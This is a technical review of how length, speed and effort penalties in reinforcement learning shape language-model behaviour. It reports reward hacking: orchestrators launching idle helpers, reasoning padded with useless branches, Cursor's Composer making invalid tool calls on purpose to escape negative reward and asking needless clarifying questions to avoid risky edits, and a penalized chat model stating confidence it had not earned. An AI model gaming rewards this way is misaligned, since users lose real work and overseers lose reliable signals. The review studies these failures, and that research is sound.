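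Li and colleagues tried gating the length penalty at several thresholds when training a chat model on a reward model's score. Every gated version earned less reward than ordinary GRPO and produced shorter responses than the original model. The multiplicative penalty matched GRPO's reward with responses of moderate length. Li and colleagues attribute the gated versions' results to the jump at the threshold. But their coefficient for chat was only 0.00133, which lowers the reward of an average response by about 0.1%. If they used the same penalty in this comparison, the jump was tiny and could have had such a large effect only if GRPO's rescaling magnified it.

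A penalty that starts at the threshold lowers a response's reward when the response improves just enough to reach it, while a bonus that starts there raises the reward. Liu and colleagues used such a bonus in training for programming, where the main reward was the share of tests a program passed and the brevity bonus applied only if it passed all of them. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets no credit for being short, which may waste some signal, but fixing the last error never lowers its reward. The comparison with multiplication covers gated penalties and provides little evidence about gated bonuses of this kind.

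### Long wrong answers and hard problems

The main drawback of a gate is that it leaves long wrong answers unpenalized, and models tend to write most when they are failing. Parmas and colleagues point out that when a system samples several answers at once and picks the best, the longest one can determine how long the user waits. In the AIME results with GRPO and a weight of 1.0, adding the gate raised the share of answers over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%.

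One compromise is to penalize long wrong answers without rewarding short ones. According to Li and colleagues, the reward for the model Kimi k1.5 worked this way. Wrong answers in the shorter half of the group's range of lengths got no adjustment, and those in the longer half got a penalty that grew with length. For the four wrong answers above, the adjustment is 0 at 100 and 300 tokens, −0.375 at 800 and −0.5 at 900. A 100-token guess no longer scores better than a 300-token attempt, but both still score better than the longer attempts. When Li and colleagues trained with this rule, training collapsed, which they attribute to the lack of a full gate.

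With a gate, the policy also learns little about length from hard problems, which are often the ones where it uses the most tokens. If a group contains exactly one correct answer, GRPO gives that answer the same advantage whatever its length, as long as its reward stays above 0, because the rescaling removes the effect of the reward's size. The policy needs at least two correct answers in a group to learn which length is better. With eight answers per problem, that happens in about 74% of groups when the policy succeeds 30% of the time, but in only 6% when it succeeds 5% of the time.

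This isn't obviously bad, because finding a solution matters more than shortening it when the policy solves a problem one time in twenty. But developers who add a length reward to cut costs will save less than they might expect on the hardest problems.

A correctness gate is only as reliable as the checker. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a 100-token guess has a 25% chance of passing. With a length penalty of 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, the guess gets an average reward of about 0.24 even with the gate, while 1,000 tokens of reasoning with a 30% chance of success gets 0.15. Lucky guesses are much rarer on questions that require a number or an expression.

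### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Peng and colleagues also criticize gated penalties for being fixed per token, regardless of how much reasoning a problem needs. They call this the difficulty-penalty mismatch. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 1,700 tokens on a GSM8K problem and 12,200 on an AIME 2025 problem. With a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a typical correct answer would lose less than a tenth of its reward on the easy problem and about 60% on the hard one. A penalty mild enough for the hard problem would barely affect the easy one.

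They therefore multiply the length part of each correct answer's advantage by $\rho$, the fraction of answers in the group that are correct. If one answer in eight is correct, that answer gets an eighth of the full length pressure. Gating the penalty so that it applies only to correct answers already reduces the average pressure on hard problems, so the extra factor makes the total pressure proportional to $\rho^2$. At a success rate of 25%, the total is a sixteenth of the pressure on a problem that the policy always solves.

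Removing the factor left accuracy on MATH-500 unchanged at about 86%. On AIME 2025, removing it saved only 624 tokens per answer, and accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, the same as before training. This is the clearest evidence that adjusting for difficulty helps, though AIME 2025 is another set of only 30 problems. When Peng and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in a separate test, accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 23.1% to 24.9%, so the 26.5% may have been a lucky run.

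Length penalties can also do the most harm on easy problems. Li and colleagues compared several methods on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 after 800 training steps. One method gave no reward for correct answers longer than 4,000 tokens. Another used a gated penalty based on how many standard deviations an answer's length was from the group's average.

| Method | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
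|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| No reward above 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Gated penalty in standard deviations | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The fixed limit hurt the policy's performance on hard problems, while the gated penalty hurt it on easy ones. For example, when asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the policy wrote one line of faulty algebra and answered −2i, when the correct answer is −2 + 7i. Li and colleagues explain that answers to an easy problem are nearly the same length, so the standard deviation of their lengths is tiny and a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. Their own penalty divides by the average length instead, which doesn't shrink towards zero as the policy's answers become more similar in length.

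That may be only part of the explanation. Peng and colleagues' method also measures length in standard deviations, yet it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 81.2% to 85.0%. In their tests, GRPO with a plain linear penalty reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 76.1% and shortened answers from 1,683 tokens to 421. A likely common factor in the failures is GRPO's own rescaling, which Peng and colleagues' method doesn't use. When every answer in a group is correct, length is again the only difference, and GRPO magnifies it just as it does when every answer is wrong. A gate doesn't prevent this, because all the answers pass it.

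Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer earns the highest reward. For the remaining groups, they choose the strongest penalty that almost never gives a negative advantage to a top-scoring answer of average length. They also prove that no penalty can protect every correct answer. If nearly all the answers in a group are correct, any penalty, however small, pushes the longest correct answer below the group's average score, so training discourages it.

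Another approach penalizes long wrong answers in full but reduces the penalty for correct answers to hard problems. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, puzzles and two other kinds of task, with a cap of about 16,000 tokens. Their penalty applies only in a buffer just below the cap, where it rises steadily from 0 to 1. A wrong answer receives the full penalty, while a correct answer receives the penalty multiplied by the group's success rate. With a 4,000-token buffer, for example, the full penalty for a 14,000-token answer is 0.5. If a quarter of the group is correct, a correct answer of that length loses 0.125 and a wrong one loses 0.5.

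This rule applies whether or not an answer is correct, but it avoids most of the problem with the four wrong answers. A wrong 100-token guess and a failed 10,000-token attempt both incur no penalty, so giving up early earns no more than a serious failed attempt. Only failed attempts that run close to the cap earn less than a wrong guess. The trained model was more accurate than the original on four benchmarks, including AIME 2025, and its answers were 30% to 50% shorter. That comparison covers the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment for difficulty contributed, and Pardinas and colleagues did not compare their method with other difficulty-dependent penalties using equal computing power.

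## Rewards for speed in agents that work in parallel

When parts of a task run at the same time, the number of tokens in a response is no longer a good measure of how long the user waits. If three copies of a model search three websites at once, the user waits only for the slowest search, although the company pays for all three. Some developers therefore reward agents for working in parallel, but an agent can earn this reward by launching parallel work that the task doesn't need.

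### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose a main agent spends one step assigning searches to three helpers, the helpers take 4, 6 and 10 steps, and the main agent then spends one step writing the answer. The agents take 22 steps in total, but the critical path is 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 steps.

| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical path |
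|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 21 | 21 |
| Three helpers taking 4, 6 and 10 steps | 22 | 12 |
| Three helpers taking 7, 7 and 6 steps | 22 | 9 |
| Helpers taking 4, 6 and 10 steps, and a useless one taking 5 | 27 | 12 |

Dividing the work more evenly shortens the critical path. Adding the useless fourth helper doesn't change the path's length, so a reward based on that length gives the main agent no incentive either to launch the helper or to leave it out.

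### Kimi's reward for launching helpers

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the company trained the model to manage helpers. Training updates only the main agent, or orchestrator, which decides when to launch helpers and what to ask of them. The helpers are frozen earlier versions of the model. Moonshot froze them because the team's final answer is not a reliable measure of each agent's work. The answer can be correct even if a helper made a mistake, or wrong even if most helpers did well. Freezing the helpers also means that only the orchestrator can learn to game the reward.

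The reward has three terms:

$$R = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the task. The first term rewards launching helpers. Moonshot added it because an orchestrator tends to end up doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that never launches helpers cannot learn when they would have been useful.

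Rewarding an orchestrator for each helper it launches lets it raise its reward with helpers that do nothing. Suppose each helper added 0.05 to the reward. Ten idle helpers would then add 0.5, as much as raising the chance of solving the task from 40% to 90%. The report uses the term "spurious parallelism" for launching many helpers without meaningfully dividing the task.

The middle term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of helpers that complete their subtasks. It should discourage the orchestrator from launching helpers with impossible or meaningless assignments. Trivial assignments are harder to rule out. If two of three helpers finish real subtasks, the completion rate is 67%. If the orchestrator adds seven helpers that only have to reply "done", the rate rises to 90%, unless the completion check detects that those subtasks were empty.

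As a stronger protection, Moonshot gradually lowers both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. After that, launching a helper raises the reward only if it improves the result. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes the two terms as temporary scaffolding, useful while the orchestrator learns to launch helpers but harmful if they remain. The orchestrator may return to working alone if the terms are removed too early, or learn to exploit them if they stay too long. Moonshot has not published its schedule, and Zhang found no theory for choosing one.

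Moonshot also limits each attempt by its critical path instead of its total number of steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $t$ numbers the stages of the work, $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, and the second term is the number taken by the slowest helper. In the example with three helpers, the first stage counts as 1 + 10 steps and the second as 1, for a total of 12. A task that would take one agent 21 steps therefore fits within a limit of 15 if the orchestrator divides it well. Kimi's announcement of the model explained that extra subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the critical path. But subtasks that don't shorten it don't hurt either, as the useless fourth helper showed. If the orchestrator learns to launch idle helpers, the habit could persist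 after the rewards for launching helpers are removed.

The published evidence doesn't settle whether that happened. *Kimi K2.5* names spurious parallelism as a form of reward hacking, but its account of the reward gives no example, no rate and no comparison with a run without the completion term. Moonshot's engineers may have seen the behaviour in training, or they may only have guarded against it. Accuracy and the number of helpers working at once rose together during training, as one would expect if the helpers were useful.

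The finished system also outperformed a single agent on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web. Its F1 score was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent, and it reached a given score with 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps. These results show that many of the helpers did useful work, but not how many were unnecessary, because unnecessary helpers wouldn't change either number.

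*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, measured the number of helpers separately from the time they saved. Kimi K2.5 had the most helpers running at once on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. The benchmark calculates time saved by comparing each run with the same helpers working one after another, so speeding up unnecessary work still counts as time saved. Moonshot has kept the training method, which Kimi's help page for the later K3 version, *Agent Swarm*, lists alongside a limit of 300 helpers.

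A limit on critical steps also does not limit the length of each step. Moonshot handles tokens separately with Toggle, a method that alternates between training with and without a token budget. The budget applies only to problems that the policy already solves often enough. The engineers added the alternation after they saw that models trained under a rigid budget still cut their reasoning short when they later had more tokens. Toggle reduced an earlier Kimi model's output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance. The engineers did not report testing it on the orchestrator.

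### A ratio that useless branches improve

Parallel work can also take place within one model's reasoning. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to split its reasoning on mathematics problems into branches, which the server generates at the same time, and then to continue from their combined text. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus for acceleration:

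$$\min\left(0.5\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right),\ 0.2\right)$$

$L_{\text{longest}}$ is the length of the critical path in tokens, and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the length of all the text the model generated. Only correct answers received the bonus.

The bonus rises when the critical path gets shorter, but also when the total token count grows. Suppose a solution has 600 tokens of sequential text and two useful parallel branches of 200 tokens each, so its critical path is 800 tokens. The table shows what the policy earns for different changes to this solution.

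| Solution | Total tokens | Critical path | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 800 | 0.10 |
| Two useless 200-token branches added | 1,400 | 800 | 0.20 |
| More useless branches, longer critical path | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Sequential text divided into useful branches | 1,000 | 600 | 0.20 |

The two useless branches double the bonus without saving any time. The third solution is 25% slower than the original but gets twice its bonus, the same as the last solution, which is 25% faster than the original. Using fewer tokens can even lower the bonus. If the policy cut one of the original branches from 200 tokens to 100, the critical path would stay at 800 and the bonus would drop from 0.10 to about 0.06.

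Lian and colleagues anticipated this kind of reward hacking and saw no clear evidence of it in their experiments. They attribute this to the well-structured examples from which the model first learned to branch, a limit of 40,000 tokens per solution, and the small, capped bonus. The token limit probably did little. On the AIME 2024 problems, the trained model's critical path averaged 16,900 tokens, so the model could have reached the maximum bonus with about 28,200 tokens in total, well below the limit. The cap does limit the reward for padding, because further branches add nothing to the bonus once the total reaches 1.67 times the critical path.

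One of their comparisons looks more like the feared behaviour than they suggest. They trained one version with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation and another without it. The last column gives the bonus for a correct answer at each version's average lengths.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy | Total tokens | Critical path | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential model | 78.3% | 19,400 | 19,400 | none |
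| Branching, with division | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.19 |
| Branching, without division | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.10 |

The version trained with division earned nearly the maximum bonus, but it was slower and less accurate than the version trained without division. Lian and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every answer is correct, where division magnifies the bonus just as it magnifies a length penalty. They chose the version without division for their final model.

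If every answer had the average lengths in the table, the two policies would earn nearly the same reward, about 0.89 for the slower one and 0.88 for the faster one. Removing the division weakened the pressure to exploit the ratio, but the ratio remained exploitable. The slower policy's extra 9,000 tokens may have been padding, or they may have been real attempts that didn't help. Lian and colleagues don't report what those branches contained.

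The same results show that a ratio can overstate a system's speedup even without gaming. The final model generated 1.25 times as many tokens as its critical path contained, but it was only about 1.14 times as fast as the sequential model because it wrote more text overall. On 50 problems from MATH-500, running the branches on four graphics processors cut the average wait from 162 seconds to 142, also a factor of 1.14.

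### Adding a penalty for the critical path

Lian and colleagues suggest penalizing the critical path directly if a model does learn to pad its branches. They didn't do this because token counts are hard to put on the same scale as a reward of 1 for correctness, and a penalty that is too strong would discourage reasoning that a hard problem needs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, tried such a penalty, together with payments for two kinds of branch. Subtask branches each solve a part of the problem that the final answer needs. Trial branches try different approaches, some of which will probably fail. A wrong answer earns −1. A correct one earns

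$$R = 1 + 2\left(-\alpha z_T + \beta_{\text{sub}} z_{\text{sub}} + \beta_{\text{trial}} z_{\text{trial}} + \min(\rho\eta,\ \rho_{\text{clip}})\right)$$

where $z_T$ is the critical path's distance from the average in standard deviations, and $z_{\text{sub}}$ and $z_{\text{trial}}$ are the same measure for the share of tokens in each kind of branch. The last term is ThreadWeaver's capped bonus, with $\eta$ for one minus the ratio of critical path to total tokens. Measuring length in standard deviations solves the problem of scale, though it can exaggerate small differences on easy problems.

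Zhang and colleagues trained six versions without the latency penalty and six with $\alpha = 0.1$. The table shows results for some of these versions, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Critical path | Total tokens ÷ critical path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadWeaver | 13,300 | 1.18 | 77.6% |
| Parason before reinforcement learning | 14,100 | 1.27 | 78.3% |
| Subtask reward 0.05, no penalty | 16,600 | 1.75 | 80.3% |
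| Subtask reward 0.05, with penalty | 13,200 | 1.60 | 78.0% |
| Trial reward 0.1, no penalty | 15,700 | 1.71 | 80.4% |
| Trial reward 0.1, with penalty | 14,500 | 1.72 | 80.3% |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning improved the ratio in all six versions but also lengthened the critical path. In the clearest case, the ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.75 while the critical path grew by 18%, so a user would wait longer for a model that looked much more parallel. The ratio is also a poor guide to critical path length across systems, since Parason with a ratio of 1.60 had almost the same critical path as ThreadWeaver with 1.18.

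This doesn't establish that the policy was reward hacking, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe it that way. Accuracy rose by about two points, so some of the extra text was useful. A trial branch that fails is not padding if it had a fair chance of succeeding. All twelve versions also had a reward for parallel structure, so the results don't show how much training on correctness alone would have lengthened the critical path.

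In all six pairs, the latency penalty shortened the critical path, by 1,100 to 3,400 tokens, and slightly reduced accuracy. The penalty was least effective when the rewards for branching were strongest. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta_{\text{sub}} = 0.1$, an answer whose critical path is one standard deviation too long loses 0.2, but regains it if its share of subtask tokens is one standard deviation above average. Of the six penalized versions, only the two with a branch reward of 0.1 had longer critical paths than before reinforcement learning.

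Even a strong latency penalty would not stop every kind of padding. A useless branch that is shorter than the longest useful one doesn't lengthen the critical path, but it still raises the ratio and the share of tokens in branches. To remove the incentive to add such a branch, a reward also has to penalize total work.

### Cursor's penalty on effort

Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor with a built-in AI agent, charges for both. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model that the company built on Kimi K2.5. The length penalty starts from a single measure of effort, $x$, which is a weighted sum of:

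- the tokens in the model's thinking, its tool calls, the tools' output and the final message;
- the number of tool calls;
- the number of turns, where one turn can contain several tool calls.

If the model reads five files in one turn instead of five turns, the number of tool calls stays the same but the number of turns falls, so $x$ falls too. Reading an unnecessary sixth file raises $x$. The penalty therefore favours parallel work without rewarding it directly, and Cursor's researchers found that the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

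The penalty itself is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ set how quickly it flattens. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, chosen here to make the arithmetic easy, it becomes $2(\sqrt{1+x} - 1)$. A small task with $x = 3$ then costs 2, and a large one with $x = 99$ costs 18. The large task takes 33 times the effort and costs only 9 times as much.

After $x$ units of effort, the penalty for one more is $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 1/2$, this is 0.5 at $x = 3$ and 0.1 at $x = 99$. Cursor wanted this shape because a user who asks for a quick fix notices every extra step, whereas a few more steps matter little in a job that already takes hundreds. Peng and colleagues object to fixed per-token penalties in mathematics for a similar reason.

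Flattening also weakens the incentive to give up. Suppose the policy can abandon a hard task at $x = 3$ or work on it until $x = 99$. Giving up reduces the penalty by 16 under this curve, compared with 96 under a constant penalty of 1 per unit. Some incentive remains because the formula has no correctness gate. If $q$ is greater than 1, the total penalty cannot exceed $1/(k(q-1))$, so developers can keep it below the reward for a correct solution however long the task takes.

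Cursor's researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, for much the same reason as Lian and colleagues. Without it, a mild penalty stays mild even when every attempt in a group fails.

### What Cursor saw its models do

The researchers monitored the model for unwanted habits during training and added rewards to correct them. They observed that it sometimes left long chains of reasoning in code comments and at other times stopped using any tool except the terminal. Putting reasoning in comments would reduce the length penalty if the penalty weighted tokens in tool calls less than thinking tokens, but the report doesn't give the weights or connect the habit to the penalty.

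*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes two clearer cases of reward hacking in a different kind of training, which uses the reactions of real users and can produce a new version of the model every five hours. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. The training system had been discarding every example that contained an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Training therefore made only the failed attempts with valid calls less likely, which would be enough to increase the share of attempts with invalid calls over time. The engineers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures.

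In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to the user's code, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't specify, asking another question never became a worse option than attempting the edit. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

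Jackson and colleagues attribute neither behaviour to a reward for speed. They mention splitting code into tiny functions to satisfy a measure of complexity, but only as a general example of what models can learn. A penalty on effort would still make a needless question more appealing, because asking it takes fewer tokens and turns than making a difficult edit.

The problem could also go unnoticed in common measures of success. In a test with users, a version of Composer trained this way responded 10.3% faster, and its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. A model that asks questions to avoid risky edits would tend to improve on both measures, because questions are quick and the edits it still makes are safe. The engineers caught the behaviour because they also tracked how often the model edited anything.

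## A length penalty that made a chat model overconfident

A length penalty can also change how sure a chat model sounds, which developers rarely track. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with such a penalty, and it expressed more confidence in its answers while getting more of them wrong. They also proved that the usual tests of a reward model cannot rule this out.

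### Twelve training runs

The researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat prompts. The reward was

$$R = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{L}{100}$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and $L$ is the response's length in tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times with different random seeds. Here $\lambda$ is a price per hundred tokens, so $\lambda = 8$ costs a response 0.08 points per token on the reward model's own scale.

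| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | no change | no change |

Stated confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well that estimate separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The penalty therefore made the model's confidence higher and less informative.

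TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The gap between confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43. The fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points, and the rise in confidence accounted for the other 4.

Even a rise of 0.04 in average confidence may mean that many answers changed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the models it tested usually stated one of a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses were below 0.5. If a model states only 0.8 or 0.9, its average rises by 0.04 when 40% of its answers move from 0.8 to 0.9.

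### What the runs without a penalty rule out

The runs with $\lambda = 0$ matter most for the interpretation, because RLHF can make a model overconfident without a length penalty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference training, one with PPO and one with DPO. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before this training and bunched near the top after it.

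Lamparth and colleagues also ran RLHF without the length penalty ($\lambda = 0$), using the same starting model, prompts, reward model and number of steps. In those runs, confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. Since only the penalty differed, the change in the penalized models came from the penalty rather than from RLHF itself.

Ordinary RLHF did not change the model's confidence here, which is a little surprising because it raised confidence in Leng and colleagues' experiments. The difference is probably due to the starting models. Leng and colleagues used models that had been trained only to imitate example answers, whereas Meta had already trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on preferences, so its confidence may have been high from the start.

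The control doesn't show how the penalty made the model worse. Overconfidence can't by itself make an answer wrong, so the loss of accuracy needs a separate explanation. The penalized model may have written less before answering, which would matter more when it has to produce a name than when it has to choose a lettered option. GRPO may also have magnified the penalty, as it seems to have done in mathematics.

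### Why a price on length removes doubt

Lamparth and colleagues give two reasons for the rise in confidence. Expressions of doubt use up tokens, and reward models give lower scores to responses that contain them. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" takes about a dozen tokens. At $\lambda = 8$, the length penalty on those tokens lowers the reward by almost a full point, before any deduction from the reward model for the doubt itself.

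A reward model can score doubtful answers much lower than plain ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways of introducing an answer. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic phrases 0.82, and doubtful ones −1.86. The shortest wording therefore also scored highest, and a length penalty would widen its lead.

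In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, doubtful wording appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. As with length, the reward model greatly amplified a slight tendency in the labels.

Reward models can favour confidence even when it adds no words. Leng and colleagues took responses from a standard test set and compared two copies of each, one with an added confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, even when the test set marked the response as the worse of a pair.

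But if the reward model already penalizes doubt, ordinary RLHF should have removed it too. It may not have because doubt often comes attached to something useful. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a relevant fact and a caveat, and the reward model adds 0.8 for the fact and deducts 0.5 for the caveat. Without a length penalty, the sentence adds 0.3 to the reward, so the policy keeps it. At $\lambda = 8$, the length penalty subtracts 1.6, so the policy does better to drop the whole sentence. This would make the response more confident and less informative, but it is only a guess about what happened in these runs.

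A policy trained with a length penalty may still hedge by giving several answers if the grader is lenient. In this case, the penalty removed a different kind of hedging, the expression of doubt, because the reward model did not reward it.

Readers are more likely to rely on an answer when expressions of doubt are removed. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants chose between trusting an AI's answer about a capital city and looking it up. They trusted plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of the doubtful ones. In another version, the AI was emphatic about five wrong answers in the first 20 questions. Participants made the right choice on 86% of the next 30 questions, even though the AI's wording was reliable by then. In a separate group, whose AI had been too doubtful at first, the figure was 98%.

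### Graders that pay for admitting doubt

A length penalty need not suppress expressions of doubt when the grader rewards them. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Many of the unanswerable ones were school mathematics problems with a number missing. The grader gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer or for declining to answer an unanswerable question. One version of the reward subtracted 0.0001 for each token above a minimum length.

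With that penalty, the models got better at recognizing questions they couldn't answer. Saying that a number is missing takes few tokens and earned the full reward, so the models could be both brief and honest. A version without the penalty also improved, so much of the improvement probably came from the grader. On answerable questions, however, the penalized models' accuracy fell by 9 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the version without the penalty, and their average reasoning shrank from 1,055 tokens to 275. Lamparth and colleagues also found a loss of accuracy, but the overconfidence they found did not appear here.

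Leng and colleagues changed the reward for confidence directly. In one method they retrained the reward model to score a preferred response higher with a high confidence rating, and a rejected response higher with a low one. In the other they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a response gains 0.8 if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below.

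Both methods generally reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They were less consistent at making confidence higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the second method lowered a Llama model's calibration error from 0.47 to 0.33 when the model reasoned before answering. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.59 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A model can reduce calibration error without improving this separation by lowering its confidence on right and wrong answers alike. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes the same problem in reasoning models, where a calibration reward merely shifted stated confidence among a few familiar values.

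Calibration also can't replace correctness as a goal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that training on calibration rewards alone led to degenerate solutions. A policy can be perfectly calibrated by always answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. The paper's method rewards both correctness and calibration, and it beat the alternatives on both.

### How far the experiment reaches

With four seeds for each setting, the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but all twelve runs used the same small model, prompts and reward model. The reward model is from the Skywork family, in which *One Bias After Another* had found a bias against expressions of uncertainty. A reward model with less of this bias might produce a smaller effect, and a larger policy might lose less accuracy from shorter answers.

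The penalty was also crude. It subtracted the same amount per token from the reward whether the response was good or bad. Most chat prompts have no answer that a program can check, so the correctness gate that helped Han and colleagues in mathematics isn't directly available. A multiplicative penalty like the one Li and colleagues used would still be possible, but they didn't examine how it affected confidence.

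Besides length, confidence and accuracy, Lamparth and colleagues measured how often the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and found that the length penalty had no significant effect on this. A model that dropped safety warnings or useful examples could have produced the same results.

### What can happen when developers remove one bias

Adding a length penalty and discarding the length head in *ODIN* are both ways to remove a single bias from a reward. Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes of such a fix by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward. They check whether the true quality of the responses changed and whether any other spurious trait did. A trait is spurious if it adds no information about quality once you know the response's other traits.

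| True quality | Other spurious traits stay the same | Another spurious trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class their own experiment as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality. The outcome can also depend on the responses that developers used to design the repair. For example, a correction based on people's judgments may fall into a different category from one based on a language model's judgments.

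The categories have some odd consequences. Any change in another spurious trait counts, even a welcome one, so a length penalty that also reduced flattery would be a "contaminated" success. The definitions also use averages, which can hide a loss of information. If the model's average confidence had stayed at 0.80 while its AUROC fell to 0.5, the table would have shown no change in confidence, even though readers could no longer use the model's confidence to spot errors.

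### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as RewardBench, and count how often it ranks the better response first. They may also measure how strongly its score still depends on length. If they designed the repair to remove that dependence on the same set, the model is bound to pass the length test. But the trained policy writes new responses, in which length may correlate differently with other traits.

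Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the fixed set can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in the set. They prove this by constructing four situations with identical test results but different outcomes.

Suppose responses have three traits, measured in standard units: length, confidence and true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the repaired reward leaves out length. The four situations share a test set and both rewards. They differ only in how length correlates with the other traits in the starting policy's responses.

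Training under a KL penalty, the term that keeps a policy near its starting point, has an exact solution in this setting. A reward for one trait also raises every trait that correlates with it. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation of length with confidence in the starting policy's responses, and $\rho_q$ its correlation with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated with each other. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy's averages by

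$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_c}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_q}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the four starting policies give these results:

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
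| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
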